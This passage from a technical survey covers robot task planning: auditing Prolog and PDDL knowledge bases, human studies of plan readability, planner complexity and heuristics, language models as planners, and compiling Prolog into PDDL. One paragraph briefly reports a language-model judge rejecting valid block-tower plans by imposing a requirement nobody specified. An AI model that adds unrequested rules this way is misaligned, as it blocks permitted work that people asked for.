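An auditor can also question the knowledge base without making a plan. Saccon and colleagues see this as an advantage of Prolog over planning systems based on PDDL, which they call static. As an example, take an action that lifts a block without requiring it to be clear. With actions in the five-part form used for the block example, this query finds any such action:

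```
?- action(Name, Needs, _, _, Effects),
   member(del(at(Block,_,_)), Effects),
   \+ ( member(clear(B), Needs), B == Block ).
```

The query looks for an action that removes a block from its place but does not require that block to be clear. (The symbol `\+` means "it cannot be shown that".) If Prolog answers "false", every action that moves a block requires it to be clear. This check covers all plans at once and takes almost no time, but the auditor has to think of the error first.

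### Do people find the errors?

Programs can do all the checks described so far. The other main argument for symbolic plans is that people can read them, but there is much less evidence for this. AIhub's *Think like a human* (2023), for example, says logic programs are easier to understand because they are close to natural language, but cites no test with readers. Saccon and colleagues call their knowledge base "human-readable, and understandable", though their experiments evaluate the language model and the planner rather than the knowledge base's readability.

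In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people. They then tested it with 62 participants. Each participant saw 30 capture-the-flag game boards, each with a rule, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time.

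The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned towards that answer and missed most of the rules that allowed a loss. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but replacing the formula with indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

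This is harder than checking one plan, because the reader has to imagine every plan that the rule allows. But an auditor who wants to know what a robot will never do has to do the same.

People do better with a single plan in plain English. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 participants to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. On average, participants judged 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly, or 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. With an explanation, the average rose to 1.76, but the explanation included whether the plan was correct, so the increase isn't evidence that participants could find the mistake themselves.

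Readable names can mislead. Gauthier and colleagues asked 93 people to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. Many people would pick up a mug and then open the fridge, but a one-armed robot has to open the fridge first. The researchers suspect that participants read "PickUp" as the human action, even though they knew the robot had one arm. Watching a simulation raised accuracy by up to 18% on plans that failed because of an unmet precondition, but the simulation could display an error message, so this gain partly reflects the benefit of a validator. Watching it did not significantly improve accuracy on plans that ran to the end, where participants had to judge whether the result was right.

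Two small studies looked at the action descriptions themselves:

- Strobel and Kirsch (2015), in *Planning in the Wild*, gave eight people who were new to PDDL six minutes to find 17 planted errors in a 54-line file. They found 7.6 on average, and 10.3 when the editor coloured the syntax.
- Liang, Pellier and colleagues (2018), in *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments*, had 11 people teach a robot to move a block and then review the preconditions and effects. Nobody noticed at first that the target had to be empty. After watching the robot fail, everybody did.

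Liang and colleagues' result seems to me the most informative of these, because a validator can't detect errors like the missing condition. Almost half of the participants expected the robot to take the occupied place into account, even though the description didn't mention it.

There is less evidence about behaviour trees. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that practitioners mostly found them easier to understand than state machines, but this is their opinion, not a test of whether they could find errors. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) measures readability by counting graphical elements. In *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017), several users deleted trees they hadn't written and started from scratch, which suggests that an auditor might also struggle with someone else's tree.

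The claim that people can audit symbolic plans by reading them is mostly untested. The few experiments used small problems, and people still missed many errors.

### Correct according to the file

Saccon and colleagues write that Prolog "guarantees formal correctness". This is true in the sense that a plan follows from the knowledge base, but the knowledge base may be wrong. If someone deletes the condition that the target must be empty, "move b1 to (3,1)" becomes a legal first move even though b2 is there. A validator that reads the same file will accept the move, even if the validator is formally verified, because the proof covers its algorithm and not the rules in the file.

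Extra safety rules help only if they are correct, and people sometimes make them too weak. *Right or Wrong* (2024) found that about 15% of the formulas novices wrote in first-order and temporal logic were too permissive, compared with about 7% in simpler logics. Language models make similar mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the most common fault in failed translations was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the requirement was violated.

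Some rules are difficult to write at all. Hemken, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSky*, consider a care-home robot that has to clear a resident's table without moving personal things. On the table are dirty dishes, a newspaper and a diary. Their PDDL action for removing an object has this precondition:

```
(non_personal ?obj)
```

The file labels the dishes and the newspaper as non-personal and the diary as personal. The goal is for every non-personal object to be gone and every personal one to remain. Under this model, no valid plan can move the diary, but that guarantee depends on a person having decided in advance what counts as personal.

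Suppose the table also holds a letter, which the file labels neither personal nor non-personal. The robot can't remove the letter because nothing in the file states that it is non-personal. The goal is also impossible, because it requires each object to be either non-personal and gone or personal and still there. The planner finds no plan, so the dishes stay on the table too. If the precondition were "not personal" and the goal were only to remove everything not labelled personal, the robot would take the letter away. Both versions look like reasonable translations of "don't move personal things", and a validator would accept the plan that removes the letter.

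Hemken and colleagues doubt that this approach can scale to a general-purpose robot, because someone would have to consider every action, object and policy. Many social norms are not in any document an engineer could translate, but a language model has picked up many of them from its training text. When Hemken and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4 the same task, it left the diary alone without being told to label it. It also left the newspaper, which their PDDL file allows the robot to remove. Only the resident could say whether it should be removed. The older ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes moved the newspaper.

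The judge in Gauthier and colleagues' system can apply requirements that nobody specified, which is both a strength and a weakness. Seven times, it flagged a robot using a knife close to a person, although no written rule covered knives. It also rejected two plans for a tower of blocks because it required the tower to be inside a box, which nobody had asked for.

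## Why symbolic planning slows down and what speeds it up

PLANTOR took 39 seconds to plan for 20 blocks, although only three of them had to move. A planner spends time instantiating the actions and searching for a sequence of them that reaches the goal. Adding objects slows both steps, while a longer plan mostly slows the search.

### How many actions there are

To instantiate the table-to-table move, a planner has to choose an arm, a block, a starting position and a different target position. With 3 arms, 20 blocks and 24 positions, there are 3 × 20 × 24 × 23 = 33,120 versions of this one action, compared with 3 × 5 × 9 × 8 = 1,080 for the same 3 arms with 5 blocks and 9 positions. The number of positions affects the count more than the number of blocks because every move involves two positions. In general, an action with *k* variables and *n* objects to choose from has up to *n*^*k* versions.

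Very few of these moves are legal at any one time. If each of the 20 blocks has its own place on the table, only four positions are free, so 3 × 20 × 4 = 240 of the 33,120 moves are legal. A Prolog planner like PLANTOR's searches for the legal moves again in every state it reaches. Most PDDL planners list the possible actions once, before the search, and try to keep the list short. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical planner, which skips any action that contradicts a permanent fact, then removes actions whose preconditions can never be true together and actions that can't affect the goal.

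ASP planners usually have to instantiate the actions for every time step as well. Son and colleagues give the example of a one-line rule for the Towers of Hanoi, which has 12 versions per step with four discs and three pegs. The shortest solution takes 15 moves, so the solver needs 180 versions of the rule.

### How the search grows

If *b* actions are legal in every state, there are *b*^*n* sequences of *n* actions. PLANTOR's 20-block problem has roughly 460 legal moves, so there are about 45 billion sequences of four moves.

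Many of those sequences lead to the same state, so a planner can save work by recording the states it has already reached. But even without stacking, 20 different blocks on 24 positions can be arranged in 24!/4!, or about 2.6 × 10²², different states.

Complexity theory suggests that no method will remove this problem entirely. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for propositional STRIPS, the form a planning problem takes after instantiation. A computer can therefore decide the question with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

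The problem is harder still for PDDL files with variables. Borgwardt (2026) describes it as EXPSPACE-complete in *Automated Planning with Ontologies*, a result from a 1995 paper by Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian. It is harder because a short file can describe an action with many variables, and instantiating that action can produce exponentially many versions. If the domain stays the same and only the number of blocks grows, the number of variables *k* is fixed, so the number of versions doesn't grow exponentially.

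These results are about the hardest problems the languages can express, and a given robot task may be much easier. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, point out that anyone can solve the standard blocks problem by taking all the stacks apart and then building the new ones. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. A general-purpose planner isn't given this method, so it needs some other way to avoid most of the search.

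### Estimating the distance to the goal

The usual solution is a heuristic, a function *h* that estimates how many more actions it takes to reach the goal from a given state. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. A* search adds the number of actions already taken to the estimate and continues from the state with the lowest total. If *h* is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, A* returns a shortest plan.

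A planner can compute an estimate from the action descriptions alone by assuming that actions never make anything false. This is called the delete relaxation because it ignores the set del(*a*). Once a fluent becomes true it stays true, so a block that moves from (1,1) to (2,2) counts as being in both places. Plans are much easier to find in this simplified world.

In the two-block problem, the table-to-table move requires that no block is at the target. The relaxation needs positive conditions, so a planner replaces this one with a fluent such as free(2,2), which becomes true when a block leaves and false when one arrives. Three goal fluents are missing in the initial state: at(b1,2,2), at(b2,2,2) and on(b2,b1). Moving b1 to (2,2) adds the first, and putting b2 on top of b1 adds the other two. No single action adds all three, so the shortest relaxed plan has two actions, which is also the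 true distance to the goal.

The estimate is more useful for choosing between the four legal first moves:

| First move | Estimated moves left | Actual moves left |
|---|---|---|
| b1 to (2,2) | 1 | 1 |
| b2 to (2,2) | 2 | 3 |
| b1 onto b2 | no plan | no plan |
| b2 onto b1 at (1,1) | no plan | no plan |

After the second move, the estimate is too low because the relaxed plan includes two actions that the robot can't both perform. It puts b1 on b2 at (2,2), which adds at(b1,2,2), and b2 on b1 at (1,1), which adds on(b2,b1). The last two moves are dead ends because the example has no action for taking a block off a stack, and the relaxation detects this. A greedy search therefore picks the right first move immediately, wherever that move appears in the file.

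The relaxation also handles irrelevant objects well. Unless one of PLANTOR's 17 irrelevant blocks is in the way, moving it brings no goal fluent closer and so doesn't lower the estimate.

Finding the shortest relaxed plan is too slow for large problems, so planners approximate it. The FF heuristic finds a short way to achieve each missing fluent separately. In the initial state, it would achieve at(b2,2,2) by moving b2 across the table and on(b2,b1) by stacking b2 where b1 stands now. With the move for b1, the total is three actions instead of two. FF is therefore not admissible, but it is quick to compute and usually guides the search well. LAMA, a well-known planner built on the Fast Downward system, combines FF with landmarks, which are fluents that every plan must make true at some point.

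Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested a simple Python planner on 720 tasks from the 2023 International Planning Competition. It solved 120 tasks without a heuristic and 243 with FF. However, FF made no difference in the Spanner domain, where a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once, which is a delete effect. In the relaxed world, one spanner can therefore tighten every nut, so FF's estimate doesn't reflect that the worker has walked past a spanner needed later.

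### ASP and PDDL planners compared

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues compared the ASP solver clingo with two PDDL planners based on Fast Downward. They expected the PDDL planners to do better on long plans, and ASP to do better with many objects or complicated rules. Their results mostly confirmed this, although their PDDL planners dated from 2011.

In the first problem, a robot has to visit several rooms in an office, some of them behind closed doors. Two rooms are accessible from each other if they are directly connected, share an open door, or are both accessible from a third room. This rule is recursive, so opening one door can make many pairs of rooms accessible from each other. Clingo was much faster when the robot had fewer than eight rooms to visit, but its planning time rose more steeply as the number of rooms grew.

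The second problem was to build a tower from blocks lying on a table. The PDDL planner took about as long for a tall tower as for a short one, but it slowed down a lot when the number of blocks rose from 15 to 60. Clingo slowed down as the tower got taller and was less affected by the extra blocks. When Jiang and colleagues stated the goal with the recursive predicate "above", clingo's times hardly changed, while the PDDL planner's rose considerably.

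In the third problem, about couples going on hiking trips, ASP's advantage with many objects depended on the kind of object. Clingo handled extra cars and tents better than the PDDL planner did, but not extra couples or places. When the number of couples doubled from 5 to 10, clingo's average instantiation time for a single trip rose from 16.0 to 354.2 seconds, while the search itself still took less than 0.8 seconds. Jiang and colleagues suggest that instantiation slowed because some actions involve two couples and two places. That can't be the whole explanation, since doubling the couples would only quadruple the versions of such an action and the time rose 22-fold.

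Jiang and colleagues say that both sides produced identical plans, but this isn't guaranteed for the two problems with recursive rules. The optimal PDDL planners didn't support derived predicates, so Jiang and colleagues used LAMA for these problems, which does not guarantee a shortest plan. Finding any plan is easier than finding a shortest one, so LAMA's advantage on long office routes may partly reflect an easier task. But LAMA can keep looking for better plans after finding its first, and the paper doesn't specify when timing stopped.

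### Logic programs can be fast

*Planning as Tabled Logic Programming* (Zhou, Barták and Dovier, 2015) acknowledges that Prolog is no longer competitive for planning but shows that Picat, a related language, can be. Picat uses tabling, which stores the result of a computation and reuses it when the same computation comes up again, so the planner does not explore the same state twice.

When plan length is limited, a planner that skips every state it has already seen can miss a plan, because a state that fails with one move left might succeed with three. Picat stores how many moves were left when a state failed, and tries the state again only if more are left this time.

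Picat also lets the programmer choose a compact description of a state. In a problem about trucks delivering packages, Zhou and colleagues leave out the packages' names and record only their locations and destinations, so packages that share both are interchangeable. The same approach would help PLANTOR. If its 17 irrelevant blocks had no names, the number of arrangements on the table would fall from 2.6 × 10²² to about 73 million.

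Zhou and colleagues tested Picat on nine domains from the 2014 planning competition, with 30 minutes per problem. It found optimal plans for 147 of the 171 problems, while SymBA*, the PDDL planner that won the competition's optimal planning track, solved 87. Picat solved only 73 without tabling and 118 without heuristics. Picat also doesn't instantiate actions in advance, which avoids running out of memory at that stage, though the table of states can become large.

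The comparison isn't quite fair to SymBA*, because the Picat programs contain advice written by people who understood the problems. In the delivery problem, for example, a truck always unloads a package as soon as it reaches the package's destination. This advice and the compact descriptions can matter more than tabling. In a domain about making sandwiches for children, Picat solved all 20 problems even without tabling, while SymBA* solved three.

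ASP planners benefit from similar help. In *plasp 3*, Dimopoulos, Gebser and colleagues (2018) added a heuristic to clingo that works backwards from the goal. If a fluent is true at one step, the solver first tries assuming it was already true at the step before. On 76 problems, this raised the number solved from 52 to 68, and letting Fast Downward simplify the problems beforehand raised it to 76. Average time fell from 335 seconds to 124 and then to 4, counting each unsolved problem as 900 seconds.

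Fast Downward's preprocessing speeds up planning by making the instantiated problem smaller. With *n* blocks, a simple encoding has a separate true-or-false fluent for each thing block 1 could be standing on. Fast Downward replaces these fluents with one variable whose value is whatever block 1 is standing on. The solver then has fewer variables to handle, and the encoding already rules out a block standing on two things at once.

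On a broader set of 1,067 tasks, the best version of plasp solved 756, compared with 853 for Madagascar, a specialised planner based on propositional logic. Dimopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to instantiation and the details of the heuristics. On blocks problems, however, plasp solved 93 of 102 and Madagascar solved 61. Planners that use logic programming therefore need not search as slowly as PLANTOR, which has neither a heuristic nor a compact way to treat irrelevant blocks.

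### Language models as planners

For several years, researchers found that language models could not plan reliably, even on small problems. This is no longer true of the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models the PDDL files for 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 competition. The models had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The symbolic planners they were compared with had 30 minutes and one processor core per task. The validator VAL checked every plan from a language model.

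The researchers also replaced all the names in the files with random strings. A symbolic planner ignores the meaning of names, so its results stay the same. These are the numbers of tasks solved, including results from 2026:

| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (symbolic) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
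| LAMA (symbolic) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these tasks are very large, with up to 477 blocks, and several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Newer models have come out since, so the table probably understates what language models can do now.

In its reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the domains despite the random names, so similar problems in its training data may have helped it. But on the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with normal ones, so it can evidently work with the formal structure of a problem it hasn't identified.

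The results vary a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34.

A robot might have to use a smaller model that fits on its own computer, and the evidence for smaller models is less encouraging. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single steps, such as whether an action is legal, but barely improved answers about which states are reachable or which fluents are landmarks. Letting a model keep notes of its search in files didn't help much either. A symbolic planner handles reachability and landmark questions with approximations that take little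 compute, such as the delete relaxation.

Even the best models can be too slow for a robot that needs a new plan because somebody has moved a block. The symbolic planners typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, but Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens, which would take 11 minutes at 100 tokens per second.

### Language models as authors of heuristics

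A language model can also write a heuristic for a whole domain in advance, so that the robot can plan with an ordinary search and no language model. Corrêa and colleagues asked models for 25 Python heuristics per domain, tested them on training tasks and kept the best one. The heuristics from DeepSeek-R1 solved 373 of the 720 test tasks. The best traditional heuristic in Fast Downward solved 324, even though Fast Downward is written in C++ and runs much faster than the Python planner that ran the generated heuristics. Generating the candidates cost about 77 cents per domain.

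This arrangement is also better for an auditor than asking the model for a plan. The search still checks every precondition, so a bad heuristic can make planning slow or the plan longer than necessary, but it can't put an illegal action in the plan. The heuristic is an ordinary program, and *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), which uses Rust, notes that people can inspect, debug and test such code.

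Pereira and colleagues go further and have the language model prove that its heuristic never overestimates. GPT-5.6 Sol writes both the heuristic and the proof in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker like Isabelle's. One of its heuristics is for a lift that carries passengers between floors:

*h* = 2*W* + *R* + *F*

Here *W* is the number of passengers waiting, *R* is the number riding, and *F* is the number of other floors where the lift still has to pick someone up or let someone out. A waiting passenger has to board and leave, which takes two actions, and a riding passenger only has to leave. Each floor counted in *F* needs at least one lift movement. If the lift is at floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 5, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which is the exact number of actions needed.

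The proof shows that *h* is zero when everyone has arrived and that no action can lower it by more than one. A plan from a state with *h* = 4 must therefore have at least four actions. The proof holds for buildings of any size, whereas tests could only cover particular examples.

With five minutes per task, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. Much of the gain came from the Spanner domain, where the new heuristic counts the remaining spanners and rejects states with too few. Without that domain, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion solved 191. LeanPlan also solved more of the 270 tasks from three new domains that could not have been in GPT-5.6 Sol's public training data, 67 to Scorpion's 51.

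Language models sometimes produce heuristics that already exist. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) asked models to improve a planner that started with no useful heuristic. One run produced FF, which the models had evidently memorised. This hardly matters for a robot if the heuristic works.

### Planning within seconds

Giving a planner more time helps less than one might expect. When Pereira and colleagues ran Scorpion without a useful heuristic, it solved 116 tasks in the first second, 139 within ten seconds and no more than 166 in the full five minutes. The search grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so a planner given 30 times as long may manage only a few more steps.

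Better guidance makes a bigger difference. LeanPlan solved more of the 900 competition tasks in ten seconds than Scorpion's recommended version did in five minutes. That version spends up to ten seconds preparing its heuristic before it starts searching, which is reasonable in a competition but awkward for a robot. A robot usually doesn't need the shortest plan, so a planner like LAMA that accepts any valid plan is often more practical.

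LeanPlan's preparation is done once per domain and took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 on average. A robot that moves blocks can reuse the result for every new arrangement, but if an engineer changes the actions, the proof no longer applies and someone has to run the process again. LeanPlan also does not use a heuristic if the task violates an assumption behind the proof, which happened with three of the 1,170 test tasks.

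Large problems remain difficult. LeanPlan solved only 53 of the 595 competition tasks that had more objects than any training task, and Scorpion solved 13.

LeanPlan also accepts only a basic form of PDDL in which every action has the same cost. It can't handle PLANTOR's overlapping actions with durations, or recursive rules like those for "above" and for accessible rooms. To use a fast PDDL planner with a knowledge base full of such rules, an engineer has to either find a planner that supports the rules or translate them into something simpler.

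## How a logic program is compiled into PDDL

For problems too large for PLANTOR's own search, Saccon and colleagues suggest using a PDDL planner. This requires first compiling the Prolog knowledge base into PDDL, which means translating it automatically so that a plan for the PDDL problem gives a plan for the original one. A search in December 2026 found no tool that does this for Prolog robot knowledge bases, so the speed-up for a system like PLANTOR remains a guess. The closest is perhaps the system in Tosello (2022), *A Planning Domain Definition Language Generator, Interpreter, and Knowledge Base*, which stores pieces of PDDL in a knowledge base and merges them into new planning domains, but works from PDDL rather than Prolog rules.

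Researchers have compiled several related languages into PDDL, and their results suggest which parts of a Prolog knowledge base would be easy to translate.

### Translating an action

Most of an action translates mechanically. As an illustration, here is the stacking move from the two-block example in Prolog:

```
action(
  move_table_to_block(Agent, Block, X1, Y1, X2, Y2),
  [available(Agent), clear(Block), ontable(Block), at(Block,X1,Y1),
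   clear(Other), at(Other,X2,Y2)],
  [],
  [agent(Agent), block(Block), block(Other), Block \= Other,
   pos(X1,Y1), pos(X2,Y2)],
  [del(ontable(Block)), del(at(Block,X1,Y1)), del(clear(Other)),
   add(on(Block,Other)), add(at(Block,X2,Y2))]
).
```

The test `Block \= Other` requires two different blocks. Without it, the arm could put a block on top of itself. The PDDL version is:

```
(:action move-table-to-block
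  :parameters (?a - agent ?b ?other - block ?from ?to - position)
  :precondition (and (available ?a) (clear ?b) (ontable ?b) (at ?b ?from)
                     (clear ?other) (at ?other ?to)
                     (not (= ?b ?other)))
  :effect (and (not (ontable ?b)) (not (at ?b ?from)) (not (clear ?other))
               (on ?b ?other) (at ?b ?to)))
```

**Variables become parameters.** The Prolog name omits the block underneath because Prolog finds a value for `Other` while testing the conditions. In PDDL, `?other` must be a parameter because the effects mention it. The second step of the plan becomes `(move-table-to-block a1 b2 b1 p31 p22)`, which names both blocks. PDDL objects are names rather than pairs of numbers, so (3,1) becomes `p31`.

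**Conditions become preconditions.** Entries in the first list stay the same, and entries in the second get a "not". In the table-to-table move, `at(_,X2,Y2)` in the second list means that no block may be at the target, which PDDL expresses with "not exists". Translating the underscore as a parameter, as in `(not (at ?other ?to))`, would be wrong. The planner could then move b1 to (3,1), where b2 is, by choosing b1 as `?other`, since b1 isn't at (3,1).

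Permanent facts with one argument, such as block(b1), become types. Permanent facts with several arguments, such as that arm a1 can reach (2,2), become static predicates, which are ordinary predicates that no action changes.

An action's add and delete lists become its PDDL effects, with each deleted fluent wrapped in `not`. If an action adds and deletes the same fluent, the fluent is true afterward in PDDL. A Prolog planner that applies these changes from left to right would make it false if the deletion came last.

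The initial state and the goal go into the separate problem file:

```
(:objects a1 - agent  b1 b2 - block  p11 p22 p31 - position)
(:init (at b1 p11) (ontable b1) (clear b1)
       (at b2 p31) (ontable b2) (clear b2) (available a1))
(:goal (and (at b1 p22) (ontable b1) (at b2 p22) (on b2 b1)
            (clear b2) (available a1)))
```

**Start and end pairs become durative actions.** Since version 2.1, PDDL has been able to express PLANTOR's separate start and end of a move as a single action:

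```
(:durative-action move-table-to-table
  :parameters (?a - agent ?b - block ?from ?to - position)
  :duration (and (>= ?duration 2) (<= ?duration 10))
  :condition (and (at start (available ?a)) (at start (clear ?b))
                  (at start (ontable ?b)) (at start (at ?b ?from))
                  (at start (not (exists (?other - block)

(at ?other ?to)))))
  :effect (and (at start (not (available ?a))) (at start (not (clear ?b)))
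               (at start (not (at ?b ?from)))
               (at end (at ?b ?to)) (at end (clear ?b))
               (at end (available ?a))))
```

In PDDL, the time limits that PLANTOR gives to its integer program are part of the action. PDDL also labels conditions that must hold throughout the move `over all`. The Prolog pair tests conditions only at the start and end of the move, so a translator can't determine which ones should hold throughout. In this example, the target should stay free throughout the move, because otherwise two arms could set out for the same place.

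### Rules become derived predicates

A Prolog knowledge base usually contains inference rules as well as actions. These two rules define "above" for towers of any height:

```
above(X, Y) :- on(X, Y).
above(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), above(Z, Y).
```

Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel (2005), in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms*, combine both rules in one PDDL definition. With longer variable names, it looks like this:

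```
(:derived (above ?upper ?lower)
  (or (on ?upper ?lower)
      (exists (?middle)
        (and (on ?upper ?middle) (above ?middle ?lower)))))
```

To evaluate it, a planner starts with no block listed as above any other and applies the rule repeatedly until a pass adds nothing. Suppose b4 is on b3, b3 on b2 and b2 on b1. The first pass adds the three pairs of blocks that touch. The second adds b4 above b2 and b3 above b1, the third adds b4 above b1, and the fourth adds nothing. The planner repeats this calculation in each new state.

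A Prolog planner typically stores the state in a list and passes it to every rule, so a translator has to remove that extra argument. Prolog also lets a predicate have both stored facts and rules, but a PDDL action can't set a derived predicate, so the translator usually splits such a predicate in two. Actions change the first, and the second is true whenever the first is true or a rule implies it.

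Derived predicates can make actions much shorter. In Thiébaux and colleagues' version of the blocks world, actions directly change only which blocks are on the table and which blocks are on which others. The only direct effect of picking a block up from the table is that the block is no longer on the table. The rules then imply that the robot is holding the block, because the block is neither on the table nor on another block, and that the hand is no longer empty.

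Some actions would be very hard to write without such rules. Thiébaux and colleagues mention an electricity network in which a planner opens and closes switches to restore power. One switch can cut off or reconnect many lines, depending on how all the other switches are set. A recursive rule can determine which lines have power by following the connections from each source, but there is no natural way to express this in an action's effects.

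### Negation and stratification

Rules that use "not" can go wrong if they refer back to themselves. Suppose an engineer wants one arm to wait while the other works:

```
waits(a1) :- \+ waits(a2).
waits(a2) :- \+ waits(a1).
```

The rules allow either arm to be the one that waits. A Prolog query about whether a1 waits never terminates, because checking a1 requires checking a2, which requires checking a1 again. An ASP solver returns two answer sets, one for each possibility. PDDL rules must give exactly one result in each state, so PDDL excludes this kind of recursion.

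The condition that excludes it is stratification. A set of rules is stratified if one can sort the derived predicates into levels so that

- a rule for a predicate uses only derived predicates from the same level or lower ones, and
- wherever a rule negates a derived predicate, that predicate is from a strictly lower level.

The planner finishes each level before starting the next, so it has derived everything that is true at a level before it applies any rule that depends on something being false there. For example, "above" can be on level 1 and "x and y are in different towers" on level 2, because the second requires that neither block is above the other. The two waiting rules can't be ordered this way, because each would have to be on a lower level than the other. Thiébaux and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the levels or shows that there are none.

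The official PDDL standard is stricter than the stratification rule that many papers use. The 1998 language had axioms. Version 2.1 dropped them because their meaning was unclear, and version 2.2 brought them back for the 2004 planning competition. As Grundke and Röger (2025) point out in *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic*, version 2.2 lets a rule negate only basic predicates, which actions set directly. A rule can therefore negate "on" but not "above", so the rule about different towers would violate the standard.

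Grundke and Röger prove that this restriction does not limit what the rules can express. Their procedure removes the forbidden negations by adding, for each derived predicate, a second one that is true exactly when the first is false. But a planner can establish "b1 is not above b4" only once it has stopped finding new pairs, so the procedure also adds predicates that compare when two facts appeared, for instance whether one came in an earlier pass than the other. A fact that never appears counts as later than all the others, so the rules can identify it without using a forbidden "not".

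This compilation makes the file larger. A level with *m* predicates gets 5*m*² comparison predicates and *m* opposites. A level containing only "above" therefore gets six new predicates, including five comparisons that each take four blocks as arguments. With 20 blocks, each comparison has 20⁴ = 160,000 instances, compared with 400 for "above". A planner that accepts stratified rules directly will usually be more practical.

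Even a correct file can cause trouble in Fast Downward, the system behind many PDDL planners, because it first simplifies the rules. Grundke and Röger found that this step can turn stratified rules into unstratified ones when a predicate's definition refers to itself inside a "for all", as in "a block is stable if everything it stands on is stable". Fast Downward would rewrite this rule as "a block is stable if it does not stand on anything that is not stable" and split it into two rules that negate each other's predicates. For a particular problem with a fixed list of blocks, a translator can avoid this by writing out the "for all" block by block, though this makes the file longer.

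### What does not carry over

Lists are the most obvious loss, because a Prolog program can describe a tower as [b3,b2,b1] and build lists of any length, whereas a PDDL problem has a fixed set of objects. A translator can replace the list with facts about which block is on which, but this may lose the useful ability to leave objects unnamed. Zhou and colleagues' delivery program, for example, keeps unnamed packages in lists. PDDL would need a name for every package, so interchangeable packages would become different objects again.

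Prolog also depends on the order of conditions, whereas PDDL allows them in any order. In the stacking action, `Block \= Other` comes after block(Block) and block(Other). If it came first, neither variable would have a value yet, and the test would always fail because Prolog could still make them equal. Order also matters in recursive rules. Thiébaux and colleagues give an equally good definition in which x is above y if x is above some z and z is above y. If the rule is written that way in ordinary Prolog, with the recursive call first, a query with a negative answer never finishes.

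The cut, written as an exclamation mark, tells Prolog to commit to a choice. This example picks an arm for a block:

```
arm_for(Block, a1) :- in_reach(a1, Block), !.
arm_for(Block, a2).
```

If a1 can reach b1, asking Prolog which arm should take b1 returns only a1. But asking whether a2 may take b1 returns yes, because the first rule doesn't match a question about a2 and Prolog never reaches the cut. No single derived predicate can reproduce both answers, so an engineer has to decide what the rule was supposed to mean, and probably add the condition that a2 takes only blocks a1 can't reach.

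Zhou and colleagues' rule to unload packages on arrival is a similar commitment. Getting the same behaviour in PDDL would require giving every other action an extra precondition that no package on board is at its destination.

Finally, a Prolog program can change itself while it runs by adding or removing facts and rules. Changes to facts can often become action effects in PDDL, but new rules and objects can't, because a PDDL file is fixed once planning starts. If the robot discovers a third block, the system has to write a new problem file and plan again.

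### Why not remove the derived predicates?

Many fast planners don't support derived predicates, so a translator that targets them must compile these away too. Thiébaux and colleagues show that when the rules aren't recursive, the translator can replace the predicates with their definitions without making the file grow too much or changing the length of the plans.

For recursive rules, however, Thiébaux and colleagues prove that no translation can keep both the domain file and the plans to polynomial size, even with unlimited computing time. The proof assumes, as most researchers believe, that EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, differs from PSPACE, the class solvable with polynomial memory. With recursive rules, even deciding whether a one-step plan exists can take exponential time, because checking that step's precondition may require a very long chain of deductions.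 Without rules, polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a plan of polynomial length exists. A compact translation would therefore let a computer solve every EXPTIME problem with polynomial memory.

An older method by Gazen and Knoblock keeps the file small by turning each rule into an action. If the goal is for b20 to be above b1 in a tower of 20 blocks, the plan needs 19 extra steps to establish this, one for each block above b1. The robot can skip these steps when carrying out the plan, but the planner still has to find them.

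This method also fails when a derived predicate must be false. In a concrete version of an abstract example from Thiébaux and colleagues, an alarm rings whenever a door is open, and the goal is an open door with no alarm ringing. No plan can achieve this. After the translation, however, the planner can open the door and skip the action that concludes that the alarm is ringing, and the plan counts as valid. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a translation without this flaw, but its plans can still become exponentially longer.

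In tests, a version of the planner FF with even a simple implementation of derived predicates clearly outperformed the original FF running on translated files.

### Compiling ontologies

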